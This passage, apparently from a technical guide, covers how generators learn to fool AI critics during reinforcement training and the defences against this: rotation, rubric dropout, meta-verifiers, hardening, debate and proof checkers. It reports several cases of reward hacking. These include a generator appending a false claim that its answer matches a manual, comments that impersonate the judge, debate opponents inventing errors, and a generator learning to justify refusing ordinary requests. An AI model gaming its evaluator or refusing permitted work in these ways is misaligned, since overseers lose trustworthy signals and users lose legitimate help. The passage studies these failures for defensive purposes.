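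The critic approved 90% of correct drafts and 23% of wrong ones in the first month, according to a re-review of that month's answers. By the acceptance formula, a critic with those rates would accept 90% of all drafts only if practically every draft were correct. So the team also has people re-review 200 accepted and 100 rejected answers from the latest month, without showing them the critic's verdicts.

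| | First month | Latest month |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 70% | 90% |
| Accepted answers found wrong | 20 of 200 | 51 of 200 |
| Rejected answers found correct | 23 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Share of all drafts that are correct | 70% | 70% |
| True acceptance rate (*s*) | 90% | 96% |
| False acceptance rate (*f*) | 23% | 76% |
| Discrimination (*J*) | 0.67 | 0.20 |

The lower half of the table can be calculated from the upper half. In the latest month, the critic accepted 90 of every 100 drafts, and 25.5% of those, or about 23, were wrong. It rejected the other 10, of which about 3 were correct and 7 were wrong. In total, about 70 drafts were correct and 30 were wrong, and the critic accepted about 23 of the wrong ones.

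The change in the share of correct drafts has a sampling margin of error of about 7 points. The generator may have improved a little, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in approvals. The critic still gives the old answers the same verdicts, so the generator has probably learned to produce drafts the critic approves.

To find out why the critic passed 51 wrong answers, the team reads them. Of these, 38 end with the claim that the answer matches the product manual, which the generator can't open. The team resubmits those 38 unchanged, and 36 pass. With the last sentence removed, only 9 pass. The team also adds the sentence to 50 wrong answers that the critic rejected in the first month, and 33 of them now pass.

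The sentence is therefore causing many of the wrong approvals. The old seeded errors did not reveal this because none of them contained the sentence. The critic now approves about 230 wrong answers per 1,000 drafts, up from 70. So the company has good reason to restore the first month's prompt while it repairs the critic.

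## Rotating critics, auditing them and adding outside checks

The company in the last example can go back to its old prompt, but if the optimiser keeps working against the same critic, it may find the same sentence again. To prevent this, the company could vary the critic, audit it, or add evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

### Rotation

A pipeline rotates critics when it picks one at random from a pool for each judgment. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a generator can't adapt to a single wording. Rotation takes little extra compute because only one critic runs at a time.

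Suppose the pool has five critics and one of them misses a certain flaw. An answer with that flaw then earns an average reward of 0.2. On a problem that the generator solves 10% of the time, an honest attempt earns an average of only 0.1, so training still favours the flawed answer. On a problem it solves half the time, an honest attempt earns 0.5, so training favours the honest attempt. If all five critics miss the flaw, the flawed answer earns the full reward of 1 and rotation makes no difference.

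On the hardest problems, GRPO may not train the generator to drop the flaw. Suppose one critic marks a whole group of eight wrong answers, one of which contains the flaw. Four times out of five, the critic rejects all eight, so every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing. The fifth time, the flawed answer gets an advantage of 2.65. The flaw spreads about a fifth as fast as it would with a single fooled critic, but it is never penalized. If one of the other answers is correct, that answer's advantage averages 2.46 and the flawed answer's only 0.04. Rotation therefore protects best on problems the generator can sometimes solve, but generators tend to exploit critics on hard ones.

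An answer's average reward under rotation equals the average of the scores all five critics would give it. Rotation takes a fifth of the computation of running all five, but its rewards are noisier.

No one seems to have published an experiment comparing a generator trained against rotating critics with one trained against a single critic. Gupta and Joshi compare ten kinds of remedy for critic errors, and rotation isn't among them. The closest test varied the rubric but used the same judge throughout.

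### Varying the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. At each training step, they removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the rewards comparable. Every 20 steps, the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to other questions as a reference check. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

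| | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, best score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical questions, average late in training | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science questions, best score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science questions, average late in training | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Peak scores were similar, so the main benefit was a slower decline afterward. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, but removing too many criteria lowers scores. On medical questions, removing 60% of them did slightly worse than removing none.

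Removing criteria at random doesn't change which answers do best on average. It makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of shortcuts. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together gave better results. Critics with the same blind spot would probably cause the same problem in a rotating pool. A pool of nine may contain only about two effective votes.

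### Ignoring answers on which judges disagree

A pipeline can also run two judges on every answer. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions. The model scored 0.338 on HealthBench when DeepSeek-V3.1 was its only judge and 0.296 when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was. Averaging the two judges' ratings gave 0.307, which was worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

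The researchers then replaced an answer's reward with its group's average, giving it an advantage of zero, whenever the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. This affected about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347. A different pair of judges, also weighted by confidence, reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

An answer that fools only one judge gains half the reward under averaging but no advantage under this rule. The rule doesn't help when both judges make the same mistake, and it may discard an answer that one judge correctly marked as unsafe. The gain depended heavily on the threshold. In a smaller test with the first pair, thresholds of 15%, 25% and 35% all did worse than no filter. The researchers chose 30% using questions from the same benchmark, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high. On a science test with known answers, the improvement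 over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

*OSReward* (2026) tests judges of agents that operate computers. A vote among three top judges beat the best single judge by about one percentage point, at several times the cost. In 99% of cases at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote can't identify which judge to believe in a particular case.

### A critic for the critic

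In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a second model to check a critic's reasons. They first trained the critic, called a verifier, to list the faults in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score came to a mathematician's. The verifier could therefore earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invented the fault.

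To prevent this, mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports, and the researchers used the grades to train a "meta-verifier" to check whether the stated faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier still scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier both awarded those grades and supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier grades highly.

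The meta-verifier checks only the faults that a report lists, so it can't catch one that the report omits. DeepSeek deals with omissions by running the verifier many times. If each run independently has a 20% chance of noticing a fault, eight runs all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 runs almost never do. Extra runs don't help if the verifier can't recognise the fault at all.

The same procedure produced new training data as the generator improved. If enough runs gave a proof the same low score and the meta-verifier confirmed their reasons, the proof received that score. If no run produced a confirmed fault, the proof counted as correct. Uncertain cases were sent to experts or dropped from the data set. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

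DeepSeek also rewarded the generator for assessing its own proofs accurately. A generator whose proof scores 0 can receive a reward of up to 0.24 for rating the proof as a failure, but nothing for rating it as perfect. This discourages false claims of success as long as the verifier can detect the fault.

For the hardest competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results are much better evidence than the meta-verifier's grades.

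### Retraining a critic on the generator's tricks

Retraining a critic on the generator's recent outputs, as DeepSeek did, can keep it from falling behind as those outputs change. A team can also search for tricks that fool the critic and train it to reject them.

Gupta and Joshi report on AdvJudge-Zero, a hardening experiment in which Li, Wu and Liu trained a generator on maths problems against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. In 5 of 10 runs on one data set, the generator collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on short pieces of text they had found would fool it.

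Hardening cut the average number of false approvals per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses seen across two data sets. The median fell less sharply, from 168 to 40, because a few runs with very many false approvals had raised the original average. When the researchers searched again, they still found new text that made the hardened judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers. They tested only one pairing of generator and judge.

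Similarly, soon after Lyu and colleagues blocked their generator's first exploit, it found a new one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when both models keep adapting, they may settle on cheating that is harder to detect. Retraining also needs a trustworthy source of labels, because a critic that labels its own new examples will repeat its mistakes.

### Debate

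In debate, an opponent argues against the generator's answer before a judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to play both generator and opponent. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read the solution and the opponent's objection, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the opponent received 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

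Without an opponent, the generator learned to write comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's verdicts became less and less informative, and the generator's accuracy fell from its peak. With an opponent, the verdicts remained informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the 4.7-point gap left without it. The lasting accuracy is probably more useful than the two-point higher peak, since a team without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

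The opponent also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop an opponent from explaining a subtle error. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more by objecting and eventually did so almost every time. In preliminary tests, a fixed opponent worked no better than none, which suggests that the opponent has to learn alongside the generator.

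Debate also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The arguments were often dishonest, with the opponent inventing quotations and errors. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy almost up to the level of debate with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues found no such benefit with a stronger judge.

Training took longer, partly because half of each batch went to the opponent. The results also come only from maths, where an objection can point to a definite error. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the generator's accuracy rose but the opponent increasingly misled the judge with false objections. They attribute part of the difference to easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training.

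### Occasional trusted checks

A team that can't run a trusted checker on every answer may be able to use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by replacing their flawed critic with an exact checker on some training steps. When the critic's error caused a plateau, using the exact checker every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the error caused a collapse, the same schedule slowed it only slightly, and preventing it took the exact checker every second step.

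The exact checker usually didn't stop the generator from using the trick. Once every answer contained the trick, the flawed critic approved them all, and the generator learned only from the steps that used the exact checker.

Correct labels for a small share of the problems can also help when the generator's majority vote supplies the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

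Even a weak outside check can improve a vote. In another experiment, only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool approved were correct, but giving those answers extra weight beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.

Whether a check is worth running depends on its own errors as well as the generator's. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After an outside program pointed out errors and GPT-4 revised its plans, 88 were valid. When GPT-4 judged plans instead, it caught only 7 of 45 invalid ones and wrongly rejected 1 of 55 valid ones, for a *J* of about 0.14. Samani and Atkeson suggest using a model's record to decide how often an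 outside program should check it.

### Proof checkers

A formal proof checker can accept or reject a mathematical proof without relying on a model's opinion. In Lean, a proof language, a small program verifies that every step follows from the previous ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Nobody had to read every line or trust Claude's judgment of its own argument.

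A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, in this case the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier. This is a much smaller task than checking the proof, but Lean can't do it because it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of Lean problems that reported 4,833 defects, including trivially true statements and others that nobody could prove.

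Proof checkers can also supply rewards. In JURY-RL, another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the generator's majority answer had to pass a Lean proof check. This worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with the proof check, compared with 35.56 when trained on the correct answers. However, a model translated the answers into Lean, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct. Most tasks that developers give to a critic, such as judging an essay or a research proposal, also have no formal statement to prove.

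### Checks with a guaranteed error limit

The critics in these training experiments had no guaranteed limit on how many wrong answers they would approve once a generator adapted to them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such a limit is possible. In its protocol, a language model makes a claim and a person asks for details to check. The person accepts the claim once enough checks pass, and rejects it if any check fails or the allowed rounds run out first.

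The limit depends on checks that a false claim will fail with a known probability, whatever the model answers. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. Instead of repeating the calculation, the person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the product is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time. The model can't prepare for the test because it doesn't know the column in advance.

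The table assumes that the person has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each check and that the model always gives an adequate answer when its claim is true.

| Passed checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |

More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. Human reviewers also make more mistakes when they are tired, so the limit on rounds has to reflect how long they can check reliably.

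Random checks are inefficient when a false claim has only one weak point. If a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the problem only 5% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% would take 59 random checks, so checking all 20 requirements would be easier.

A language model can act as the checker in this protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim stays below a known limit, whatever strategy is used against it. A low average error rate isn't enough. The claim must also be definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure, but only with language models in both roles. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The mathematical guarantee holds if its assumptions do, but nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out the checks.

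### Limits on review rounds

Limiting review rounds, as the Claude Code team does with its limit of three, makes accidental approvals rarer but leaves some repairable work unfinished. DeepSeek found that proofs kept improving as it raised the limit from one attempt to eight, so a very low limit would have produced fewer correct proofs.

The benefit of limiting the number of rounds depends on what happens when they run out. Zhang and colleagues' protocol rejects the claim, which makes sense when a wrong approval would do serious harm. Samanta and colleagues' self-correction loop returned to the first answer, which protected good drafts but would be unsafe if the first draft could do damage. A software team can avoid both automatic rejection and a return to an unsafe draft by sending the change to a person.

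A debate with several rounds before a single verdict differs from repeated submissions because the generator's replies give the judge more to consider. A team may therefore want to allow another reply while still limiting the number of verdicts.

### Who checks the auditor

A model added to audit the critic also needs auditing. The critic's own records aren't enough for this because they don't show which accepted answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares three cases in which the critic's records are identical but different accepted answers are correct. In one, correctness falls throughout training while the acceptance rate rises. In another, both rise.

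*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of critics for robots, recommends scoring outputs twice, once with the critic used in training and once with a panel that the generator has never trained against. A generator that has only learned to satisfy its critic should fail the second test. The panel becomes less independent once a team uses its scores to choose between versions of the generator.

A model used to audit the critic can also share the critic's weaknesses. The generator that learned to justify refusing ordinary requests fooled a gold-standard model it had never trained against. Liu and colleagues found that the generator's scores from the gold-standard model rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. An audit of a shorter training run would have missed most of the problem.

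The chain of auditors has to end with a check whose result persuasive text can't easily change. A test runs the code, a proof checker follows fixed rules, and an outcome such as a repaired machine or a failed experiment doesn't depend on how well a model described it. People can be persuaded, but they can also notice when a rubric has the wrong criteria. In DeepSeek's chain of critics, mathematicians provided the initial labels and marked the final proofs.

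These checks need checking too, but a team can usually inspect them more easily than a model's judgment. Someone can read a formal statement, run a test on a known correct program, or compare several experts' labels. Who writes the tests also matters. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models had written to repair faulty test suites rejected a patch known to be correct.

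### Matching the design to the failure

The best choice depends on how the critic fails, which a team can find out from seeded errors and blind re-review.

| Failure | Design that addresses it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The generator exploits one critic's quirk | Rotate critics, or ignore answers on which judges strongly disagree | Critics share the quirk, or honest work on a hard problem earns less than the exploit |
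| The generator overuses a few easy criteria | Vary the rubric, dropping similar criteria together | The decline continues more slowly |
| The critic invents faults | Have a second critic check each stated fault | Neither critic notices a real fault |
| The generator keeps finding new tricks | Harden the critic, or train an opponent alongside the generator | New tricks get through, or the opponent misleads the judge |
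| All the available models share a blind spot | Use a program, a proof checker, real outcomes or people | Tests miss cases, or the formal statement is wrong |
| Trusted checks are too expensive to run every time | Use them on some steps or on targeted problems | Checks are too rare to prevent collapse |
| Wrong work passes after repeated submissions | Limit the rounds and send unresolved work to a person | Some correct work waits longer |
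| The rubric leaves out something important | Have people judge overall quality without the rubric | The critic rewards the omission until someone notices |
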